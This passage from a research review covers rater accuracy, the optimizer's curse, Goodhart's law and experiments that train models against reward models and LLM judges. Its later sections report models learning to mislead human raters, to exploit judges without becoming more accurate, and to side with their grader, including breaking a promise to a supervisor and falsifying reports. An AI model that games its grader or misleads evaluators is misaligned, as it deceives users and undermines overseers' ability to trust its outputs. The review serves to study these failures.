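Raters who did better on the qualification test were slightly more accurate later, by at most about 0.01 points per response for every ten extra percentage points on the test. Raters who made a two-point error in one set but passed on another were about 0.02 points less accurate than their peers. But Ricker-Pedley found that a rule against large errors made short tests much worse at classifying raters. Developers could therefore watch a rater more closely after such an error, without automatically failing them.

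These small effects probably understate the test's value, because Palermo had no live scores from people who failed. In the same way, a college that studied only the students it admitted would underestimate how well its entrance exam predicts grades.

Palermo found no clear effect of experience, education or current work as a teacher. Raters who had worked on at least nine projects were an estimated 0.011 points more accurate than newcomers, but the margin of error includes zero. The upper end of that margin is only 0.027 points, so any benefit from experience in this programme was small.

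Studies in England mostly found the same. In *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*, Meadows and Billington compared 97 examiners with trainee teachers and undergraduates. The 359 participants marked work from an English exam for 16-year-olds. The groups were equally accurate overall, although the examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates. Royal-Dawson and Baird (2006) had 57 markers with different backgrounds score the work of the same 98 students. Teaching experience was unnecessary for most questions, but markers without it were slightly less reliable on the Shakespeare tasks.

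The evidence isn't unanimous. AQA says that teaching experience, examining experience and education do affect the reliability of marking. Palermo also cites a biology study in which the link between education and accuracy depended on how complex the answers were to judge. It seems safe to choose raters by a qualifying test when a good rubric contains most of the knowledge they need. A rubric can't supply all the knowledge needed to judge a medical answer or a difficult proof, so these results don't justify ignoring expertise there.

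### Drift and evening shifts

Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, define rater drift as change in how raters interpret and use the scoring criteria. Palermo found no meaningful change in average accuracy as raters spent more days on an item, but individual raters' accuracy varied considerably from day to day, and some raters' trends differed from the average.

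A rater's average distance from the target can stay steady even as the rater drifts from slightly too generous to slightly too strict. Palermo and two colleagues examined the direction of drift in a separate analysis of tests from 2016 to 2018. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) reports that raters became slightly stricter on short English answers. On essays, they became stricter on some qualities and more lenient on others. The estimated effect on students' results was less than one point, on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points.

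Raters have changed more in other programmes. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, found that raters of a high-school economics exam drifted towards the average level of strictness. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed raters of a national English-language writing exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' strictness and consistency were unstable and therefore difficult to predict from one year's exam to the next. Raters with a good record on an earlier project therefore still need to be checked on a new one.

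The stability in Palermo's programme also came with frequent retraining. Measurement Incorporated routinely retrained whole rooms of raters every morning, with a longer session on Mondays to restore the common standard after the weekend. A developer who trained raters only once couldn't expect the same stability.

Evening raters were 0.012 points less accurate per response than day raters, or roughly one extra point of error in every 80 responses. Palermo suggests that their shorter shifts gave them less uninterrupted practice, and that those with another job may have been tired. But raters chose their own shifts, so evening work may have attracted different people. Remote and on-site raters showed no clear difference in accuracy.

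### What records and experiments can each show

Palermo's records cover hundreds of items and several weeks of work by people who could lose their jobs for scoring badly. They can show how large different sources of error are in practice, and whether raters stay accurate after training. The raters couldn't tell which responses were being used to check their accuracy, while participants in an experiment usually know the researchers are studying their ratings.

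But the records can't show what the training achieved, because they include only raters who had completed it and passed the test. Palermo thinks that training, qualification and monitoring probably kept the differences between raters small, which is plausible but can't be confirmed without an untrained group for comparison. Randomized experiments such as Pulakos's can isolate the effect of training, but that effect may not last through a month of live scoring. A testing company could measure both the effect and how long it lasts by randomly assigning new raters to different training and then tracking their results on the hidden checks.

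### An easy case

Short answers scored from 0 to 2 are among the easier work to judge. Even a rater who gave every response a 1 would never be wrong by more than one point. In an AQA study with 43 participants, 98% of marks on a short-answer psychology question were close enough to the principal examiner's mark to count as acceptable, compared with 72% on a longer "Discuss" question worth 12 marks.

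The programme also had expert material for every kind of question. Only the research questions had individual rubrics, but raters had anchor responses for all the work they scored. Experts had also set target scores for an average of about 35 validity responses per item, each of which was scored about 43 times. This much preparation makes sense when thousands of students answer the same question, but a developer collecting labels can't do it for every prompt when most prompts appear only once.

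Expert-scored responses also stay useful for longer in school testing than in model development. According to the American Institutes for Research, Smarter Balanced created its anchor sets in 2014 and was still using largely the same ones in 2017. That works if students keep making much the same kinds of mistakes, but a developer's anchor responses may go out of date after one round of model training. Measurement Incorporated could add validity responses from live work once the programme had approved them. A developer could add new model outputs in the same way, but experts would have to keep scoring them as the model changed.

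## Theory: what a score means once outputs are selected by it

A testing company scores an essay to describe it, whereas a developer scores model outputs mainly to choose between them, by keeping the best of several or by training the model to produce more like the best. Choosing by score changes what a high score means, because outputs that raters overrate are chosen more often than outputs they underrate. The chosen outputs' scores are therefore too high on average, even when raters' errors average out to zero across all outputs. A short calculation shows how large the overstatement is and when selection starts to make the chosen outputs worse.

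### A score in three parts

Write one rater's score for one output as

score = quality + shared error + individual error.

Quality is how good the output is on the construct. As before, shared error is common to all raters, and individual error is specific to one rater. Each part is measured as a deviation from its average across outputs, so shared error here includes only error that favours some outputs over others.

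Suppose the three parts are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 for quality, 0.25 for shared error and 0.75 for individual error. A single rater's scores then have a variance of 2.

Agreement in this example is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same outputs. Both raters' scores include the quality and the shared error, so their agreement is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. Quality and shared error enter the calculation in the same way, so agreement would still be 0.625 if quality had a variance of 1.25 and there were no shared error.

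Averaging ten raters cuts the variance of the individual error to 0.075, so the average score has a variance of 1.325. Scores from two separate panels of ten would correlate at about 0.94 (1.25/1.325). But quality explains only about 0.75 of the variance in the panel's scores (1/1.325), compared with 0.50 for one rater. Adding raters cannot raise that share above 0.80 (1/1.25).

### Keeping the best of n outputs

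In best-of-n selection, the developer generates n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner's expected score depends on m(n), the average value of the largest of n draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. This average grows slowly, from 0.564 for two draws to 2.508 for 100 and about 3.85 for 10,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper bound of √(2 ln n).

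The winner's expected score is m(n) times the standard deviation of the scores. With one rater, the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.414, so the winner's expected score is about 0.80 above the mean when n is 2 and 3.55 above it when n is 100.

When quality, shared error and individual error are independent and normally distributed, each contributes to a high score, on average, in proportion to its variance. Suppose quality accounts for half the variance in one rater's scores, shared error for an eighth and individual error for three eighths. An output that the rater scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better in quality, with 0.25 points of shared error and 0.75 of individual error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves a version of this rule with a single error term.

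| Part of the winner's score | Best of 2, one rater | Best of 100, one rater | Best of 2, ten raters | Best of 100, ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.40 | 1.77 | 0.49 | 2.18 |
| Shared error | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Individual error | 0.30 | 1.33 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Total score | 0.80 | 3.55 | 0.65 | 2.89 |

(Some columns differ from their totals by 0.01 because of rounding.)

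With one rater, choosing from 100 outputs improves quality by 1.77 but raises the score by twice as much. Choosing from more outputs keeps improving quality, because quality makes up half of any high score. Error makes up the other half, so the gap between score and quality also widens.

Ten raters choose better outputs than one rater does, but the output they choose also has more shared error (0.54 instead of 0.44). Because luck with a single rater is no longer enough, an output wins by being good or by having something that all the raters overrate.

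### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this overstatement the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest example. Three options are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate of their value has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect its value to fall short of the estimate by 0.85. Choosing the highest estimate introduces this bias even though each estimate is unbiased on its own, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point about any unbiased estimate.

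The optimizer's curse weakens when one option is truly better, because that option often wins on merit. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that it weakens more slowly than the original paper stated. If the true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the best option wins 73% of the time, and the winner's estimate is still 0.54 too high on average, rather than the 0.22 first reported. The overstatement is therefore worst when the candidates are about equally good, which is likely when a capable model answers the same prompt many times.

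Something similar happens when language models revise their own instructions. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had models propose rewrites, score them on a small set of test questions and keep a rewrite if it did better. When the set had 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on it than on questions held back from the process. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They also found that a statistical model based on the normal distribution, like the one above, predicted fairly well how much of a winning rewrite's measured advantage was real.

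The usual remedy is to shrink the winner's score towards the average. In the worked example, multiplying the winner's score of 3.55 by 0.50, quality's share of the score variance, gives 1.77, the winner's expected quality. In one of Hu and Tang's checks with 16 questions, shrinking reduced the average overstatement from 5.0 points to within 0.6 points of zero.

Shrinking every score by the same proportion leaves the ranking unchanged, so it corrects the forecast without finding a better output. The correction also requires knowing quality's share of the variance in scores. Hu and Tang could estimate the error from the answers to individual questions, and a developer can estimate individual error from how much raters disagree. But the developer can't tell from ratings alone how much of the remaining variance of 1.25 is quality and how much is shared error. A developer who mistook the agreement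 of 0.625 for quality's share would expect an improvement of 2.22, which is 0.44 too high because it includes the shared error in the winner's score.

### When extreme errors decide the winner

The optimizer's curse makes results disappointing, but Goodhart's law describes a worse problem. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

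In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) formalize Goodhart's law by writing the measure as the goal plus an error. They call the law weak when further optimizing the measure no longer improves the goal, and strong when it makes the goal worse. If the error is independent of the goal, the outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

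If scoring errors follow a bell curve, large errors quickly become rare. An error at least three standard deviations above average occurs about once in 740 draws, and one at least six above occurs about once in a billion. An extremely high score is therefore much more likely to combine high quality with a moderately large error than to come from error alone. Heavy-tailed errors become rare much more slowly. Under a power law, for example, errors twice as large might be only eight times rarer. A single huge error can then produce an extreme score, and an output selected this way is no better than a random one.

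Suppose raters judge quality perfectly, except that one output in a thousand has a quirk that adds 20 points to its score whatever its quality. This is a crude imitation of a heavy-tailed error. Keeping the best-scoring of 10 outputs raises quality by 1.52 on average, and keeping the best-scoring of 100 raises it by 2.27. At 1,000 outputs the gain falls to 1.37, because an output with the quirk is selected 63% of the time. With still more outputs, quality would eventually recover, because the bonus is fixed and selection would choose the best of several outputs with the quirk. If the errors followed a true power law, selection would keep finding rarer and larger ones, so quality, if bounded, would fall back towards the average of unselected outputs.

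A high correlation between score and quality gives little protection once outputs are selected by score. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for such errors, a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.99 can become counterproductive when people select less than the top 14%. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem either, because with heavy-tailed error a model can stay very close to its reference copy and earn an enormous reward while being no more useful than that copy.

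Even normally distributed errors can cause harm if they are larger for bad outputs. Suppose half of a model's programs work and have a quality of +1, which raters score exactly. The other half are broken and have a quality of −1, and raters' errors on them average zero with a standard deviation of 3. Unselected programs have an average quality of 0. The better-scoring of two programs has an average quality of about +0.25, but the best-scoring of 100 is almost certainly broken, because at least one of the roughly 50 broken programs nearly always scores higher than every working one.

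The evidence so far suggests that such failures are possible but uncommon. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two public reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails, although they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-n selection on tasks with checkable answers. On existing sets of model answers, failures in the extreme tail were rare, and all were in code generation. In a separate experiment, one reward model scored answers to mathematics problems without seeing the questions. Accuracy then peaked at best-of-4 and was about 6 percentage points lower at best-of-256.

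Results like these apply only up to the number of outputs tested. An error that affects one output in 10,000 will rarely appear in a pool of 256, but a developer who selects more aggressively will find it.

### A cheap way to please

Quality can also fall when raters reward something that does harm. Imagine a user who is wrong about a medicine, and a set of answers that vary in two independent ways. One is soundness, x, and the other is how much the answer flatters the user by going along with the mistake, y. Both have a variance of 1. Flattery lowers quality because it leaves the mistake uncorrected, but raters like it:

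quality = x − y

score = x + 2y

The raters' error is the difference between score and quality, 3y. The scores have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a covariance with quality of 1 − 2 = −1, so expected quality falls by 0.2 points for each extra point of score. The higher-scoring of two answers has an expected quality of −0.25. The highest-scoring of 100 answers has an expected score 5.61 above average and an expected quality of −1.12, because it is on average 1.12 points sounder than the average answer but 2.24 points more flattering.

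Measuring agreement between raters wouldn't reveal the problem. If each rater also had an individual error with a variance of 1, agreement between two raters would be 5/6, or about 0.83, which is higher than the 0.625 in the first example, where selection improved quality.

Flattery does this much damage only because answers vary a lot in how much of it they contain. When all the components are normally distributed, selection lowers quality if the covariance between quality and error is below minus the variance of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a formula for this case. The formula implies that selection always raises quality if quality varies more than the error does, however negatively the two are correlated. In the flattery example, the error has a variance of 9 and quality a variance of only 2. The shared error in the first example,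 with a variance of 0.25, is too small to reverse the effect of selection.

Training may remove that protection. Best-of-n can choose only among answers the model already gives, but repeated training can make answers much more flattering than any the model originally gave.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives how much best-of-n selection changes the rate of any behaviour, including agreement with a user's false belief (sycophancy). Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user's mistake. If an agreeing answer outscores 60% of all answers on average, and a correcting one outscores 40%, the higher-scoring of two answers will agree with the mistake 60% of the time.

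In the same study, publicly available reward models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each of many prompts. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Selection strengthens whatever tendency the reward already has, so it can also make a model more truthful.

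### Measurements of the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the whole curve in 2022. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of one large reward model, which they called the gold model, as true quality. The gold model labelled pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized outputs against the smaller models, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold scores.

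The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-n it followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between selected and ordinary outputs, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Keeping the best of 100 gives a d of about 1.9. The score peaks when d is α/(2β) and is back where it started when d is α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. In reinforcement learning, log d replaces d inside the brackets.

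Independent normal errors can't produce the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to outputs moving outside the range the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

The gold model always labelled the output it scored higher as the winner, so the labels contained no rater error. All of the error came from the smaller models learning those labels imperfectly. Gao and colleagues note that a mismatch between labels and what people want would be a further source of overoptimization. Because their curve leaves out that mismatch, it measures only how far a developer can trust a reward model to reproduce its raters' judgments.

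They also calculated, but did not test, what would happen if a developer collected fresh labels and trained a new reward model several times along the way. Under simplifying assumptions, this reduces the loss that β represents but not the ordinary overstatement from noise. It wouldn't correct an error the raters share, because the same raters would repeat it in the new labels.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak changes as the number of labels, M, rises from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain grew as √(log M), so each tenfold increase in labels added slightly less than the one before.

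In some of their runs, Aouad and colleagues added random noise until about a third of the labels contradicted the gold model. The gain still grew in much the same way. But the noise was independent from label to label, so it was individual error. If the wrong labels had all favoured the same cue, the reward model would have learned that cue, and would have learned it more precisely with more labels.

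### What raters should learn

Suppose that, in the first example, two kinds of rater training both reduce individual error from 0.75 to 0.25. Good training leaves shared error at 0.25, but bad training raises it to 0.75 by teaching every rater the same mistaken cue, such as treating technical vocabulary as a sign of expertise.

| Training | Agreement between two raters | Quality of best of 100, one rater | Quality of best of 100, ten raters |
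|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 1.77 | 2.18 |
| Good | 0.83 | 2.05 | 2.22 |
| Bad | 0.88 | 1.77 | 1.88 |

Bad training produces the highest agreement. With one rater, it does no harm compared with no training, because it adds exactly as much shared error as it removes individual error. With ten raters, it makes the chosen output clearly worse, because averaging would have removed most of the individual error anyway. Replacing individual error with shared error would explain McCusker and Hauenstein's finding that instruction brought raters closer together without making them more accurate, though other explanations are possible.

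Good training also helps less with ten raters, raising quality by only 0.04, compared with 0.28 for one rater. Halving the shared error of ten untrained raters would raise quality by 0.11. A reward model trained on many labels resembles a large panel because it pools many raters' judgments of similar outputs. A developer with plenty of labels therefore has more to gain from finding the errors that raters share than from making each rater more consistent.

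Shared error may also have sources other than training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing work could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. They have no measurements yet to support this hypothesis, but they are right that averaging and agreement checks wouldn't remove such a shift.

Target scores can expose shared error if the experts who set them don't share it. It also matters which outputs the experts score. Gui and colleagues note that when n is 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. Validity responses drawn at random from ordinary outputs would almost all come from the other 99%, where raters might be very accurate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an extreme case in which a statistical model is accurate on ordinary data,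 yet the option it ranks highest achieves nothing. A developer should therefore have experts score a sample of the winning outputs, including some from the most heavily optimized version of the model.

### When raters want different things

The derivation depends on a single quality term, which a disputed construct doesn't have. Suppose half the raters want a short answer to a medical question and the other half want a thorough one. The equation would treat their disagreement as individual error, although nobody has made a mistake. Averaging the scores of more raters would remove that error and leave a score for a compromise that may suit neither group. If the developer hired only raters who like short answers, their preference would count as quality to someone who shares it and as shared error to someone who doesn't. The equation works with either definition, so someone has to decide whose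 judgment counts as quality before using it to calculate how much selection has helped.

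## Experiments that train models against a judge

In the selection model, choosing outputs by score can make them better or worse, depending on what the scorer gets wrong, and calculation alone can't settle which happens. Researchers can test this by training a model to score well with a particular scorer and then checking its outputs against correct answers. In some experiments the scorer is a reward model built to imitate people. In most of the 2026 experiments it is a judge, which here means a language model that reads an output and scores it. Only one of the experiments below also measured how well people rated the outputs before and after training, and other researchers dispute what it shows.

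### Raters before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. The study used two tasks with checkable answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. Three to five readers with no time limit had already determined the right answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

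Wen and colleagues first trained the models to imitate existing answers and programs, then trained them further against automated substitutes for a human rater. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose two because raters in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This crude reward correlated with a rater's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two raters' verdicts.

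The researchers hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, gave each ten practice items, and dropped those who were careless, cheated, or agreed with whatever the model argued. That left 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and 10 students with programming experience. Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

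RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but raters approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct, rose by 24.1 points for reading when training used the task's own reward model, and by 18.3 points for programming.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before | After | Verdicts in error, before | After |
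|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The rises are unlikely to be due to chance, because each false positive rate is based on roughly 100 questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of raters made more errors on the later outputs. The programming result has the weakest statistical support, since it comes from ten people and only just meets the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.049).

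The raters were still trying. Readers used their full three minutes on both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But while wrong programs from the initial model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the rater's tests.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with the correct answers as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the imitation raters. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

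### The dispute over the missing text

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results. They accept the general risk, which they say has already appeared in products trained on user ratings, but they object that the reading experiment gave the model few alternatives to producing misleading answers.

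The training code cut each passage to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had a stronger model compare the full and shortened passages. It judged that the shortened text contained too little information to answer between 86% and 89% of the questions. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could tell correct answers from wrong ones only by how the argument sounded. Under those conditions, a model can gain little by reading more carefully and can improve almost only by arguing more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

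Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and several changes. Both models received the full passage, the newer Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2, and the model had to reason before it answered. Accuracy rose to about 70%, whereas in the original experiment it had stalled at about 50%, the level of guessing. In another run, they kept the newer model and the new prompts but again withheld the text that had been missing from the original experiment. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full text therefore accounts for much of the gain in accuracy. The original decline also depended on the older model or the prompts, but they didn't test which.

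The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information. They argued that real raters in a hurry can't check a long article against every answer, and that earlier studies had withheld text from judges for the same reason. They added that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they had never rewarded or prompted deception.

The reply is only partly convincing. An appendix to the paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, so that choice was disclosed, but the paper doesn't mention shortening the passages for the model in training. Withholding the passage from the reward model was also a harsher limit than the one it imitated, since readers in the human study had three minutes with the passage.

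The human measurements still stand, because Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun them. Raters accepted far more of the trained model's wrong answers even when they could consult the passage, so arguments that a model developed against a scorer with no means of checking also persuaded people who had some. The study no longer supports the broader claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the reward model and the trained model can both see the information they need. In the one setting that Chandna and colleagues retested, the model learned to answer correctly instead.

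The programming result has been weakened less. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have favoured dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not retrain the programming model. The reward in that experiment was openly designed to imitate raters who run a couple of easy tests, and real developers may well have such raters.

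No one has asked people to rate the corrected reading model, which was still wrong about 30% of the time. If raters accepted 70% of its errors, as they did in the original study, accepted wrong answers would make up about 21% of all its answers, compared with 35% for the original trained model and 23% before any RLHF. The corrected training would then have produced a better model, but its remaining errors would be harder to catch, which a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss.

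### Higher acceptance without higher accuracy

A model judge costs much less than a panel of people, so researchers can repeat the training under many conditions. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer grade-school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing a solution. Training then made accepted answers more probable and rejected ones less probable. Zhou also checked the answers against the correct ones but did not use the results in training. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by using an answer format that left little room for reasoning.

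Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families, which were not used in training, also accepted more of the wrong answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
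| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| First three judges, unanimous | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the most conservative of three training runs. The unanimous panel ended up accepting an average of 65% of wrong answers across all three.

A panel that accepts an answer only when every judge agrees is a strict form of agreement check. It failed here mainly because each judge accepted so many wrong answers. Three independent judges with the acceptance rates in the table would all have accepted about 497 of the wrong answers, and the panel accepted 581. Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a fourth judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%.

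A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so it can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. At 20% accuracy, a gap of at most 80 points is possible, and Zhou observed one of 74. When the model could reason normally and got 84% right, the gap was only 9 points. Few errors got through in total, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

The effect also doesn't always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a different model, Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

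Changing the judge's procedure helped much more than changing its instructions. When told to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When required to write down its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted only about 1%. The judge could solve most of these problems, but it didn't use that ability when it started from the answer it was judging. In a separate test on programs, the same procedure helped larger judges but slightly hurt the smallest, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

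Massachusetts raters already answer the test question before they score essays, and Zhou's result gives developers a reason to try the same step with human raters. The step suits questions with a single answer that the rater can find. If raters wrote their own reply to a nervous speaker before comparing two other replies, they would gain a point of view but would still have no correct answer to check those replies against.

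### What makes a judge easier to exploit

Zhou's model judged itself and had little room to reason. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used separate, fixed judges and let the models write out their working. Wang trained two small models on the same kind of mathematics problems, in 12 pairings with eight judges. In all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance rates on held-out problems, the judges accepted more answers after training, but average accuracy on those problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any pairing. In the worst case, the judge came to accept practically every answer while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

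Wang also trained both models with correct answers as the reward. The larger model's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it had not improved when trained against them. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Its flat accuracy under the judges may be due as much to the short training recipe as to the judges.

Wang then compared two explanations for how quickly a model learns to exploit a judge. One is the gap in ability between them, in which case a judge far ahead of the model should take longer to exploit. The other is the judge's own accuracy, whichever model it is judging. In a comparison Wang specified in advance, the judge's acceptance of wrong answers moved halfway from its starting rate to 100% in about 26 training steps in the pairing with the wider gap, and in about 90 in the pairing with the narrower gap. That contradicts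 the gap explanation, although 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

The evidence is clearer on how many wrong answers the judge eventually accepted. Wang measured each judge's starting accuracy as the chance that it scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Judges that started out more accurate ended up accepting fewer wrong answers (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). But even the judge that started out most accurate, at 0.885, went from accepting 16% of wrong answers to 47%. If human raters behave similarly, a stricter qualification test would reduce this problem but not prevent it.

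Wrong answers that a model learned to get past one judge didn't always get past another. Those learned against the weakest Qwen judge hardly raised acceptance by a Llama judge, while those learned against two stronger Qwen judges partly carried over. Zhou found more carry-over. Checking outputs with a rater or judge not used in training may therefore help, but a developer would have to test whether that rater or judge is really independent.

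### Judges that agreed on a fixed test

Unlike mathematics problems, most work that needs a rater has no right answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended requests. They gave one large model, gpt-oss-120b, the role that experts have in rater training, and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, while others scored immediately. Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with this reference judge on 738 test examples, using Krippendorff's alpha (1 means perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance). They then trained language models against each judge and had the reference judge score the results.

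| Judge used in training | Agreement with reference | Reference judge's final scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned without examples | 0.85 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 0.86 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 0.86 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 0.89 | High |

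(14B means a model with 14 billion parameters. The high scores did not appear with every language model that Liu and colleagues trained.)

A qualification test based on agreement would have ranked these judges in the wrong order. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but models trained against it scored poorly with the reference judge, while models trained against a judge with an agreement of 0.86 scored high. On the fixed test, rubrics raised the agreement of an untrained 14B judge from 0.42 to 0.61 and that of a trained one from 0.88 to 0.90, but they didn't stop the language model from finding outputs that the judge overrated. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed this problem.

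The high scores in the last two rows don't show that the training succeeded either. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the highest-scoring model and found that it was not doing what users had asked. It had learned a way to earn high marks from the reference judge, and rewriting that judge's instructions to warn against the pattern did not help. The model also scored well with GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment, which preferred its outputs to those of a comparison model about 90% of the time on a public creative-writing test.

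This complicates experiments like those of Gao and colleagues, which treat a large model's scores as true quality. Enough optimization against a model trained to imitate those scores can produce outputs that the large model also scores too highly. Liu and colleagues discovered this failure by reading the outputs, which any developer can do regularly.

### Behaviour that depends on the grader

A model can also learn about its grader, the process that scores it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models come to act on what they learn about it. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, before any safety training.

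Højmark and colleagues trained copies of each version on invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. Another copy was trained on documents with these preferences reversed. If each copy uses the grader's preferred style from its own documents, the grader's preference must influence the copies more than the other party's does. The researchers used how much the two copies differed in style as their measure.

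Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but smaller and less certain on the other two. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

Another test set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then needed that tool to complete its work. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewarded honesty. The figures for the early version were 40% and 24%. The pattern was similar in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports.

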